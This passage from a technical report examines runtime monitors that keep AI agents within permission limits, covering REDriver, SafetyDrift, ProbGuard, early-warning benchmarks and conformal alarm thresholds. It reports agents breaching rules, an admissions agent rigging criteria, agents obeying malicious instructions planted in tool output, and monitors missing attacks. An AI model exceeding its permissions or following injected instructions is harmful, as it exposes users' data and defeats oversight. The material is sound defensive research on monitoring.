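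h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, at least one available action satisfies the condition. A spending limit meets this requirement because the agent can always choose not to buy anything. With an expiry time, however, the time remaining shrinks whatever the agent does. If each step takes 10 seconds and γ is 0.3, no action satisfies the condition once fewer than 33 seconds remain. The distance to an expiry time is therefore better measured directly in hours and minutes.

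### Yes/no permissions

A yes/no permission, such as one that lets an agent send mail inside the company but not outside it, has no numeric limit from which to subtract the agent's current value. Donzé and Maler's rules give every true statement the value +1 and every false one −1, so an agent that has never opened its mail tool and one that has typed a supplier's address into a draft would both score +1, because neither has sent mail outside the company. Fainekos and Pappas start from states that already have a distance between them, so for a yes/no permission somebody has to construct that distance first.

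One way is to list the conditions that together make up a violation and count those still unmet. Some agent monitors already store the state in a form that allows this. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each state as a list of true-or-false statements. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The violation has three conditions: the stove is on, the robot is outside the kitchen, and more than 10 minutes have passed. When the robot has just walked out with the stove on, only the third condition is unmet.

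Another way to measure the distance is to count the fewest actions that would lead from the present state to a violation. This requires a map of what each tool can do. It also works for numerical limits, where the count is calculated from the worst-case step. For example, the purchasing agent is one order away from its spending limit and eight full queries away from its record limit.

The two counts can disagree, as the ban on holding customers' names together with their account numbers shows.

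| The agent's situation | Conditions unmet | Fewest actions to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds names and can look up account numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Holds names, but no tool returns account numbers | 1 | None possible |
| Holds neither, but one export returns both | 2 | 1 |

Counting conditions misleads because it treats them all as equally hard to meet. In the table's second row, the agent seems close to a violation that it cannot commit, and in the third row it seems further from a violation than it is. The count also depends on how the rule is worded, since splitting one condition into two adds a step without changing the danger. It can also hide a useful numerical margin. With the stove on and the robot outside, the count is one after a minute and still one after nine minutes. In that case, a monitor should use the count to detect that only the time condition remains, and then measure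 the distance in minutes left.

Counting actions corrects the errors in the table but is often uninformative. If the mail tool accepts any address, the agent is always one action away from writing to an outsider. An agent with a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, is one action away from breaking most of its rules. The count changes during a run only if the tools force the agent through several stages, for example by requiring a manager's approval before an outside address becomes available. The count may be more useful before the run, to whoever chooses the tools. For example, removing the export in the third row raises the distance from one action to two if separate lookups remain, and makes the violation impossible if they don't.

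Neither count reflects what the agent is likely to do. An agent that has drafted a reply to a supplier and an agent that is adding up invoices may both be one action away from sending outside mail, but the first is far more likely to send it. ProbGuard therefore measures closeness by the probability that the run will stay safe, which it estimates from earlier traces.

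## How are margins to several limits combined?

At 14:00 the purchasing agent has $90 and 380 records left. It also has 2,730 minutes left of the 48 hours allowed for confirming the order it placed at 11:30. A monitor that issues one warning for the whole agent has to combine these numbers, and the result can depend on their units. A rule such as "warn when anything falls below 100" would warn about the money. With the budget in cents and the deadline in hours, the same state would read 9,000, 380 and 45.5, and the rule would warn about a deadline almost two days away.

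### Choosing a scale

Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units and gives the headroom, which is 0.18 for money, 0.38 for records and 0.95 for the confirmation. There are other ways to remove the units, and which limit is closest depends on the method used.

| Scale | Money | Records | Confirmation | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the limit left | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 | Money |
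| Time left at the present rate | 3 hours | 2 hours | 45.5 hours | Records |
| Largest permitted steps left | 0.45 orders | 7.6 queries | Does not apply | Money |

Time is the most suitable scale if a person has to respond, because it can be compared directly with how long the response takes. Steps are better for catching a single large action. The share of the limit remaining depends on how large the limit is. If the company allowed 10,000 records a day and the agent had read 9,620, it would still have 380 left, enough for the same seven full queries, but its headroom would be 0.038 instead of 0.38.

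### REDriver's single threshold

Robustness, the temporal-logic measure of distance from a violation, does not by itself convert margins in different units to a common scale. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *REDriver*, a monitor for self-driving cars. REDriver computes the robustness of the path that the driving software Apollo has planned for the next few seconds, measured against a formal version of Chinese traffic law. If the result is at or below a threshold, REDriver alters the path before the car follows it.

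In one REDriver example, a car reaches 85 km/h where the limit is 90, so the robustness is 5. In another, a car approaches a traffic light that is about to turn red, and the rule applies within 2 metres of the stop line. The planned path takes the car to 8.15 metres from the line, so the robustness is 6.15. The first number is a speed and the second a distance, but REDriver would compare both with the same threshold. If the first example used metres per second, its robustness would be 1.4 instead of 5. With a threshold of 2, REDriver would then step in, though it would not have done so when the speed was in km/h.

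Sun and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment. They ran Apollo several times in each scenario to see what robustness values came up, then tried thresholds from 0 to 1.2 in scenarios where Apollo tends to break the law. At one type of junction, Apollo alone complied in 18 of 100 runs. With REDriver, it complied in 96 at a threshold of 0.9 but only 35 at a threshold of 1.0. REDriver altered 3.6% of planned paths at 0.9 and 42.6% at 1.0. Sun and colleagues explain that many lawful paths have a robustness of 1, so a threshold of 1 makes REDriver "repair" them unnecessarily. The cluster at 1 probably comes from yes/no conditions, such as whether a pedestrian has priority. A threshold found this way can work well, as 0.9 did here, but it offers little guidance on where to set the threshold for a different set of rules.

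ProbGuard, two of whose authors also worked on REDriver, treats the mixture of scales as a fundamental problem. It gives ranges of 0 to 120 km/h for speed and 0 to 100 metres for distance, and calls normalising the two "highly non-trivial". In its seven driving scenarios, REDriver gave between 0 and 4.08 seconds of warning at a threshold of 0.4, with none in three scenarios. At a threshold of 1.2, it gave between 0.77 and 15.84 seconds.

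Mixed scales may explain part of that spread, but probably not all of it. ProbGuard puts every rule on one scale by converting it to a probability, and at its lowest threshold its warning times still ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. Wang and Wei report false alarms only for ProbGuard, so their comparison doesn't show how many false alarms would come with REDriver's longer warnings.

### The smallest margin, the mean and the weighted sum

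Once the margins share a scale, a monitor can combine them into one number. The table compares three ways to do this, at 14:00 and after each of two possible next moves. The weighted sum uses weights of 0.6 for money, 0.3 for records and 0.1 for the confirmation.

| Situation | Margins | Smallest | Mean | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 14:00 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| After four more full queries | 0.18, 0.18, 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
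| After spending the last $90 instead | 0, 0.38, 0.95 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The mean is a poor choice for permissions. At 14:00 the mean margin is half, although the agent has less than a fifth of its budget left. The mean is also 0.44 both when the agent has some money left and when it has none. Adding limits that the agent hasn't touched makes this worse. Seven of them would raise the 14:00 mean to 0.85. A weighted sum has the same fault to a lesser degree, because plenty of time to confirm an order still offsets an empty budget. Somebody also has to justify the weights.

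Using the smallest margin matches how permissions work, because the agent is within its limits only if it is within every one of them. Temporal logic takes the smaller value for "and" for the same reason. But if the margin for records falls to 0.18, equal to the margin for money, the smallest margin stays at 0.18 even though the agent is now more likely to reach a limit. If it has a 30% chance of reaching each limit by the end of the day, and the two events are independent, it has a 51% chance of reaching at least one.

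Another problem is that warnings based on the smallest margin become more frequent as the number of limits grows. If an agent has 20 limits and independently comes close to each on 5% of days, it will trigger a warning on about 64% of days.

REDriver also uses a compromise, a smooth version of the minimum:

smooth minimum = −(1/a) · ln(e^(−a·m₁) + e^(−a·m₂) + …)

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins, and a larger a brings the result closer to the plain minimum. Sun and colleagues use this formula to calculate which variable to change, because the plain minimum is hard to differentiate. The formula also responds when two margins shrink together. With their value of a = 10, the purchasing agent scores 0.17 at 14:00 and 0.11 after the four queries. How much a = 10 blends the margins depends on their scale. Margins between 0 and 1 blend noticeably, but if margins are measured in metres, one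 that is half a metre larger than the smallest has almost no effect.

The monitor can also report the margins separately, as "$90, 380 records, 45.5 hours". Each limit then has its own warning threshold in its own unit, so the margins don't need a common scale, and the person who gets a warning can see which limit it concerns. RATION, the monitor that keeps running totals of an agent's tool calls, keeps its counts separate in this way. The drawback is that someone supervising 50 agents with 20 limits each would have 1,000 numbers to read. A sensible arrangement is to keep the separate thresholds, use the smallest margin to decide which agents to show first, and display the full list for those agents.

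### Limits that exist only jointly

None of these methods helps when a limit applies only to a combination of two permitted activities. Suppose a customer-service agent may read customer records and may write to outside addresses, but may not write to an outside address after reading a record. Neither activity has a limit of its own, so each separate margin stays full whatever the agent does. A formula that combines these margins therefore gives the same result before and after the agent reads a record, even though reading it leaves the agent one action away from a violation instead of two.

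The monitor therefore has to track the joint state, as Schneider's monitor did by recording whether a program had read a file. The order of actions can matter too. An agent that sends its email before reading the record does not break this rule, so separate counts of reads and emails would not be enough.

Numerical limits can be joint as well. Suppose two purchasing agents may each spend $300 a day, but no more than $500 between them. When each has spent $240, each has 20% of its own limit left, but together they have only $20, or 4% of the joint limit. A $30 order from either agent would stay within that agent's own limit but exceed the joint one. This case is easy to fix, because the joint limit can have its own counter and its own line in the list.

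When a rule forbids a combination of facts, the monitor has to track those facts together. ProbGuard keeps all three conditions of the household robot's stove rule in one joint state, and SafetyDrift also uses a joint state with three parts. The number of possible states can double with every yes/no fact, so five facts give up to 32 combinations and ten give up to 1,024. Wang and Wei limit this growth by tracking only the conditions that the safety rule mentions and by ruling out impossible combinations. Their monitor took 13 milliseconds to look up the risk with eight states, 28 with 16 and under 50 with 32, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to choose an action. They still list scaling to more conditions as a key challenge. A joint state helps only if somebody has recognised that the combination is dangerous and written a rule against it.

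### Limits that move together

Suppose the company also sets a monthly budget and a maximum of 12 orders a day. Each purchase now reduces the margins on the daily budget, the monthly budget and the number of orders. A weighted sum that treats these as separate limits counts every purchase three times and every database query once. It will therefore overstate the danger from an agent that makes many purchases in one morning, relative to one that has read almost all its permitted records.

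In REDriver's traffic-light example, the law mentions both the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction, and on this road both are 8.15 metres. The smooth minimum therefore gives each distance half the influence on robustness. To raise the robustness from 6.15 to the example's threshold of 10, the car needs to be 3.85 metres further back. REDriver divides 3.85 by one half and moves the planned position back 7.7 metres. But moving the car changes both distances, so the robustness rises to 13.85 and the correction is twice as large as necessary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that REDriver ignores correlations between variables, and say that accounting for them would essentially mean rebuilding Apollo's planning module.

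Listing the same limit twice lowers the smooth minimum but doesn't affect the plain minimum. If the daily budget were listed twice, the smooth minimum would fall from 0.17 to 0.10 although nothing about the agent had changed, while the plain minimum would stay at 0.18. One remedy is to group the limits that the same activity uses up, take the smallest margin in each group, and combine only those smallest margins. Past traces can show which limits belong together.

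Related measurements aren't always redundant, though, as the way hospitals monitor patients on oxygen shows.

### The National Early Warning Score

A nurse checking on a patient also gets numbers in different units, such as breaths per minute and degrees. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) converts them to points and adds them up. The current version, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), uses six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each scores up to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets 2 more points, because a normal oxygen reading is less reassuring when the patient needs extra oxygen to reach it.

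| Score | Response | Minimum frequency of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine monitoring | Every 12 hours |
| 1–4 in total | A nurse assesses the patient | Every 4–6 hours |
| 3 on any one measurement | Urgent review, usually by a ward doctor | Hourly |
| 5–6 in total | Urgent review, which considers calling the critical care team | Hourly |
| 7 or more in total | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills | Continuous |

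NEWS combines a sum, which detects several moderate problems occurring together, with a trigger for one extreme value. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 lead to an urgent review, although none of them would alone.

Members of the group that designed NEWS tested it on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 patient episodes at one British hospital. It outperformed all 33 rival scores at identifying patients who would die, suffer cardiac arrest or need unexpected intensive care within 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) later compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters. It measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the chance that a randomly chosen case that deteriorates scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. NEWS reached 0.831, and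 a machine-learning score called eCARTv5 reached 0.895. The figure for NEWS varies with the patients and the method, and *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports 0.766.

A score can rank risk well even when most of its alerts are not followed by a disaster. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* examines patients at risk of one type of respiratory failure. The score (NEWS) ranked their risk of dying within 24 hours with an accuracy of 0.881, but only 3.2% of scores of 5 or more preceded such a death. Deaths are rare even among very ill patients, and treatment after an alert may have prevented some.

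Triggering on one extreme value has less support than triggering on the total. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores...*, analysed 942,887 sets of observations from a hospital that called doctors based on the total alone. The risk of a serious outcome roughly doubled with each extra point in the total. A total of 5 carried around four times the risk of a total of 3 that came from a single measurement, although the rules at the time treated the two alike.

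Adding the single-value trigger would have raised calls to doctors from 220 to 307 a day and detections of serious outcomes from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or roughly 1,000 extra calls for each extra detection. Staff at the hospital could also call for help whenever they were worried, so some patients with one alarming measurement may have received early treatment, which would make the trigger look less useful than it is. Jarvis and colleagues suggest reserving the single-value trigger for more extreme values. The Royal College kept the trigger at 3 in its 2017 update but no longer gives it the same weight as a total of 5.

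A similar score for the purchasing agent might give 1 point when less than half of a limit remains, 2 points below a quarter and 3 points below a tenth. The agent would score 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 at 14:00 and 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 after the four queries, so the score would rise even though the smallest margin stayed the same. If the agent spent its last $90 instead of making the queries, the total would also be 4, but the 3 points for money alone would trigger a warning. The practice of checking more often as the score rises would also be easy to adopt for agents.

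The evidence for NEWS does not show that a similar sum works for agents, however. The cut-offs in this example are guesses, whereas researchers could check NEWS against what happened to tens of thousands of patients. The sum also works in medicine partly because one illness, such as sepsis, can disturb several of the six measurements. When an agent is close to both its spending limit and its record limit, the common cause may just be a busy day. An extreme pulse is a bad sign in almost anyone, but an agent that uses 95% of its budget may be doing what its managers wanted.

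NEWS also relies on patients having roughly the same normal values, and the Royal College of Physicians makes exceptions for some groups. It advises against using the score for children under 16 or pregnant women, warns that it may be unreliable after a spinal cord injury, and provides a separate oxygen scale for some patients with chronic lung disease. Agents differ much more than patients do, since every company sets its own limits and can change them at any time. Points set for one purchasing agent might therefore be wrong for another, or for the same agent after its budget doubles.

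A sum also cannot represent a forbidden combination of actions. If reading a customer record and emailing an outside address each added 2 points, an agent that did both would score 4, the same as the purchasing agent after its four extra queries. The pair would need its own trigger, which would have to act before the agent sent the email.

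## Can a monitor predict a violation several steps ahead?

An agent that has read a customer record may be one email away from a violation, but the number of steps left doesn't measure how likely the agent is to send that email. A monitor can estimate the likelihood from what agents did in earlier runs after reading similar records.

One method assigns every situation to one of a few states, such as "has read sensitive data but not used the network". A program then counts how often agents in past traces moved from each state to each of the others. If agents took 200 steps from a state and 30 of those steps led straight to a violation, the estimated risk on the next step is 15%. A table of these probabilities describes a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

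To look further ahead, the program multiplies the table by itself. If P is the table and h the number of steps, then

risk within h steps from state i = the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "violated" column

An agent can't leave the violated state, because it can't undo an action such as sending an email. The chance that it is in that state after h steps is therefore the chance that it has entered it by then.

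### SafetyDrift's states and forecasts

*SafetyDrift* describes an agent's situation by three things. The first is the most sensitive data the agent has seen, in five grades from none to credentials such as passwords. The second is the most powerful tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network. The third is how far its actions can be undone, in three grades. The first two never go down during a run because each records the highest grade reached so far. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

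For example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches an internal database and stays at "safe". It then reads customers' personal details, which count as sensitive, and moves to "mild". It stays at "mild" when it saves them to a working file. When it emails the summary through an outside service, it moves to "violated" under the rules because it has combined sensitive data with an irreversible use of the network.

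The data came from 40 simulated tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. Claude Sonnet attempted each task between five and ten times, which produced 357 traces with an average of 8.3 steps. Of these, 285 went into estimating the chain and 72 into testing it. The estimated chances of moving from one level to another in a single step were:

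| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

An agent at "mild" has a 0.13 risk of a violation after one step. Over two steps, it can violate at once (0.13), stay at "mild" and then violate (0.74 × 0.13 = 0.096), or move to "elevated" and then violate (0.13 × 0.07 = 0.009). The total risk over two steps is about 0.235. The paper's figure for five steps is 0.463.

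The five-step risk from "critical" is surprisingly low, at 29.5%. According to the paper, this is due to the mix of tasks, because agents were at "mild" mostly in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, but reached "critical" in every type of task. The monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each type. In communication tasks, the five-step risk is 85.1% from "mild" and 96.9% from "elevated". In data handling, it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in the other two types it is below 5%.

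The chain also implies that any agent that runs forever will eventually commit a violation, because every level can lead to one. This matters little for agents that finish their tasks and stop. From "critical", a violation would take about 14 more steps on average (1 / 0.07), which is longer than most of the runs.

The monitor warns when the risk exceeds a threshold set for the type of task. On the 72 test traces, it caught 94.7% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 11.8% and an average lead time of 3.7 steps. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, judged each step separately and caught 52.6% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 38.2%. Adding the three most recent actions to Haiku's input raised its catch rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

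### Predicting from the type of task alone

These figures look strong, but a rule that never watches the agent would do about as well. The paper gives the number of violating traces for each type of task:

| Type of task | Traces | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
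| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A monitor that flagged every data-handling and communication task at the start and ignored the rest would catch 180 of the 186 violating traces (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%). The match on the test traces may be exact. If they had the same mix of tasks and outcomes as the whole set, this monitor would catch 36 of 38 violating traces (94.7%) and wrongly flag 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). This calculation uses the published counts and does not appear in the paper, which does not break the test traces down by type of task.

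The headline figures therefore don't show that the agent's behaviour was informative. A monitor that flagged every data-handling run, including the safe ones, would be expected to produce similar figures. A chain that also took the previous state into account predicted the next state more accurately (81.6% instead of 75.3%), but its detection and false alarm rates were identical, which supports this explanation. A more revealing test would measure how well the monitor distinguishes the 80 data-handling runs that ended in a violation from the 20 that didn't. It would also keep all runs of a task in either the training set or the test set. SafetyDrift divided its traces by type of task and outcome, so the monitor had probably been trained on other runs of the tasks it was tested on.

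The labels are also a problem because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. An agent that reads customers' details and then emails a summary that includes none of them is still labeled as violating. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. If a task requires the agent to read sensitive data and send an email, completing it counts as a violation, which may be why all 100 communication runs were labeled as violations. The labels may also make Haiku look worse than it was, since a judge that correctly approved a harmless email would be scored as missing a violation.

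The result may still be useful to a company. If the type of task predicts violations this well, the company can require approval for outgoing mail in high-risk tasks from the start, without having to forecast violations during the run.

### How ProbGuard builds its forecast

ProbGuard first appeared in 2025 as Pro2Guard, and Wang and Wei revised it in 2026. Its states come from the rule it enforces, so the states for the household robot's stove rule are the possible combinations of that rule's three conditions. In their example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, a probability of 16.85%.

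ProbGuard then computes the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe and responds when this falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ is stricter. For example, if the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, that probability might be 0.86, which triggers a response when θ = 0.9.

Rare events need special treatment. A move that never occurred in the traces would get a probability of zero, even if it could happen tomorrow. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary occurrence of every move that is physically possible:

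probability of moving from i to j = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ the total number of moves from i, and kᵢ the number of possible destinations. If a robot made 30 moves from a state with three possible destinations and never went to one of them, that destination's estimated probability is 1/33, or about 3%.

ProbGuard handles deadlines by including a countdown in the state. One traffic rule requires a car to set off within 10 seconds of the light turning green. The countdown starts at 100 and drops by one every tenth of a second. If it reaches zero before the car moves, the car enters the violated state. A countdown would also work for an agent that must confirm an order within 48 hours.

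With enough traces, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Wang and Wei calculate that this takes between 530 and 100,000 traces for household agents. For driving, a weaker form of the guarantee takes between 185 and 1,016 traces. They used 30 traces per scenario to test whether the monitor was useful with realistic amounts of data, so the guarantee does not cover their published results. Even with enough traces, it would cover only sampling error. If the states leave out something important, such as an instruction to hurry, more traces won't correct the forecast.

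### ProbGuard's warning times and false alarms

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The table gives the average warning time in seconds. For comparison, it includes REDriver, the monitor that warns when its margin becomes too small, at its strictest setting.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
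|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 75% | 100% | Not reported |

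The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where ProbGuard responds once its estimated risk of a violation exceeds 30%. At that setting, it also flagged every safe driving scenario. A monitor that flags every run can do so in the first second, so a long warning here is weak evidence that ProbGuard can predict violations.

At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. In scenario 4, its warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, less than one of Apollo's control cycles. Without REDriver's false alarm rate, we can't tell from these times which monitor is better. ProbGuard's rate of zero is also uncertain, because the safe drives came from only six scenarios. If these count as six independent cases, an actual false alarm rate of 39% would still produce no false alarms one time in 20.

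### Halting the agent or prompting it again

In the household tests, ProbGuard could respond to a forecast violation by halting the run or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning included the rule, the current state and the evidence for the forecast. After a warning, the agent decided what to do next, for example to turn off the stove before leaving.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
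|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Prompt again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Per 100 runs, halting the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented 38 unsafe runs but lost 49 completed tasks. Prompting the agent again at the same threshold prevented 27 unsafe runs and lost 12 completed tasks. It also prevented more unsafe runs and lost fewer completed tasks than halting at θ = 0.5. Halting loses many completed tasks because it ends runs that might have recovered. Without a monitor, about 41 runs in 100 were unsafe. With halting at θ = 0.9, the strictest setting, at least 87 in 100 were neither unsafe nor complete, so at least 46 of those would have stayed safe without a monitor.

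Halting the agent may still be the right choice where one violation could burn down a house, because a second prompt leaves 14 in 100 runs unsafe and works only if the agent follows it.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model might leave the stove on less often, which would give the monitor less to prevent, and it might also respond better to warnings. Wang and Wei estimated the chain from runs without warnings and did not update it during use, so even after the first warning, its forecasts are for an agent that has not been warned.

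*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tests a third response. Its monitor estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, the agent produces five candidate outputs and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. These interventions consistently reduced violations across models and environments. The experiments deliberately excluded models so capable that violations would be rare, so the benefit for the strongest agents may be smaller.

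### Forecasts that learn from whole traces

A monitor can predict failures without anyone choosing its states in advance. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on traces from four agent benchmarks, covering 17 agent designs and 39 language models. After each step, the network estimates the chance that the run will fail within a set number of further steps. It learns from the final result of each run, so individual steps don't need labels. With thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Predicting further ahead gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

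Huang and colleagues also condensed the network into models averaging 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark. These kept 90.9% of the network's score for ranking risky situations above safe ones. A few states can therefore hold most of the useful information, at least when a program learns them from the traces.

However, PrefixGuard predicts whether an agent will fail at its task, and an agent can succeed while breaking the rules. In simulated retail customer service, Huang and colleagues found rule violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. Training a monitor to predict task failure would not teach it to flag those runs.

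Some signs of failure appear early. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that, after the first quarter of a run, one method ranked failing runs above successful ones with an accuracy of 0.742, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A simpler method reached 0.629. This level of accuracy is enough to decide which runs a person should look at first, but probably not enough to justify halting them.

A language model could also make the forecast. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, suggests having the model propose likely continuations of a run, while an ordinary monitor checks them against the rules and ignores any it can't verify. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests the forecasting part with 1,000 invented action sequences, half of which end in an unethical act. The model is given only the steps before that act, each of which looks defensible. In one case, an agent handling university admissions publishes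 criteria, revises their weights and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty, all to favour candidates chosen in advance.

PreAct-Bench uses F1, a score that combines the share of bad sequences caught with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging everything would score 0.667. People scored 0.907 on a sample, after the researchers removed the weakest annotators, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. GPT-5.4 missed 30.8% of the bad sequences but raised almost no false alarms. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9%, but if 8% of sequences were bad, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Letting a model reason before answering usually lowered its score, and one version of Qwen3 fell from 0.796 to 0.588. The main errors in the Qwen3 models' reasoning were trusting formal procedure and judging each step in isolation.

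Language models also have trouble timing their interventions. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marked the first sign of danger and the step at which harm would become irreversible in each of 1,139 invented runs. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped the run between these points and named the right risk in 40.74% of cases. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of runs before the first sign had appeared, and only 0.44% too late. Stopping before the first sign is close to a false alarm, because nothing in the trace supports it yet. GPT-4o also wrote the first version of the labels, which may have helped its score, although human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of them. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may time their warnings better.

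Both tests use short invented runs and concern harm in general rather than a company's written permissions. The tests show that models can often detect where a sequence is heading, but they don't measure how well a model would predict a breach of a particular rule.

### Error rates from conformal prediction

A risk estimate of 30% doesn't tell an operator how many false alarms to expect. Conformal prediction turns any risk score into a threshold with a stated error rate. The monitor first scores a set of past runs that ended without a violation, called the calibration runs, and records the highest score in each. If n is the number of calibration runs and α the permitted false alarm rate, the recipe in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets the threshold at this position, counting from the lowest score:

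(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 runs and α = 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new safe run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs. It triggers a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, which happens at most 10% of the time. Because the method uses the highest score in each run, this limit covers the whole run, even if the monitor checks after every step.

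The guarantee holds even if the score can't predict violations. Random scores would also give a 10% false alarm rate, but they would catch only about 10% of violations.

The method can limit missed violations instead, if it is calibrated only on runs that ended badly. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets a maximum for the share of unsafe flights that get no warning by a chosen time before failure. In its tests, the measured share stayed below the maximum. Scores based on a flight measurement's predicted value also worked better than scores based on its current value, which supports forecasting over checking only the current distance from a limit. However, an agent's next step may be harder to predict than the motion of an aircraft, which follows physical laws.

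For a numerical limit, the same method can put an error margin around a forecast. Suppose that at 14:00 a program predicts the purchasing agent's spending requests will total $450 by midnight. On 19 earlier days, the program compared its 14:00 forecast with the final total, and its second-largest underestimate was $60. So with at least 90% probability, today's requests will total no more than $510. The monitor warns because $510 is above the $500 limit, even though the forecast is below it.

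Operators need to check which error the guarantee covers. Some conformal methods return a set of possible answers, such as "safe or unsafe", and guarantee how often the set contains the correct one. A monitor might then ask for help whenever the set contains more than one answer, which can happen very often even when the guarantee holds. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that the rate of such requests generally differs from the guaranteed error rate.

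The 10% is also an average over many possible sets of calibration runs, and an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, requires 95% confidence that the threshold in use meets its target. This takes at least 59 independent safe cases for a 5% false alarm rate and 29 for a 10% rate. With the threshold set at the highest calibration score, it is too low only if none of the calibration cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of safe cases. With 59 cases, the chance of this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Ten runs of the same task don't count as ten independent cases. In one of Gao's tests, with a web-browsing agent, only 23 safe cases were available, so the procedure set no threshold.

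### When the agent or its tasks change

Conformal prediction assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that they differ only by chance. A company breaks this assumption when it switches models, adds a tool, raises a limit or gives the agent new work. An attacker who adapts to the monitor also breaks it.

In Gao's main test, a monitor used the activations of an agent's language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether the agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Gao used 100 safe cases to set a threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms, then tested it on other tasks with the same model. The false alarm rate was 18.7%, or 20.0% for a version that also used the visible text. If the calibration and test cases had been exchangeable, the chance of a rate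 of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. Each case consisted of ten attempts at a task, and an alarm in any safe attempt counted, so the rates don't apply to single runs. The calibration counted false alarms the same way, however, so the counting method doesn't explain why the rates exceeded 10%.

The stricter threshold, set to allow at most 5% false alarms, produced none but caught only 2 of the 38 successful attacks. Another version of the monitor caught none of the 38, although it ranked dangerous attempts above safe ones with an accuracy of 0.922. Calibrating the threshold can't make up for a score that fails to separate the most suspicious safe cases from the dangerous ones.

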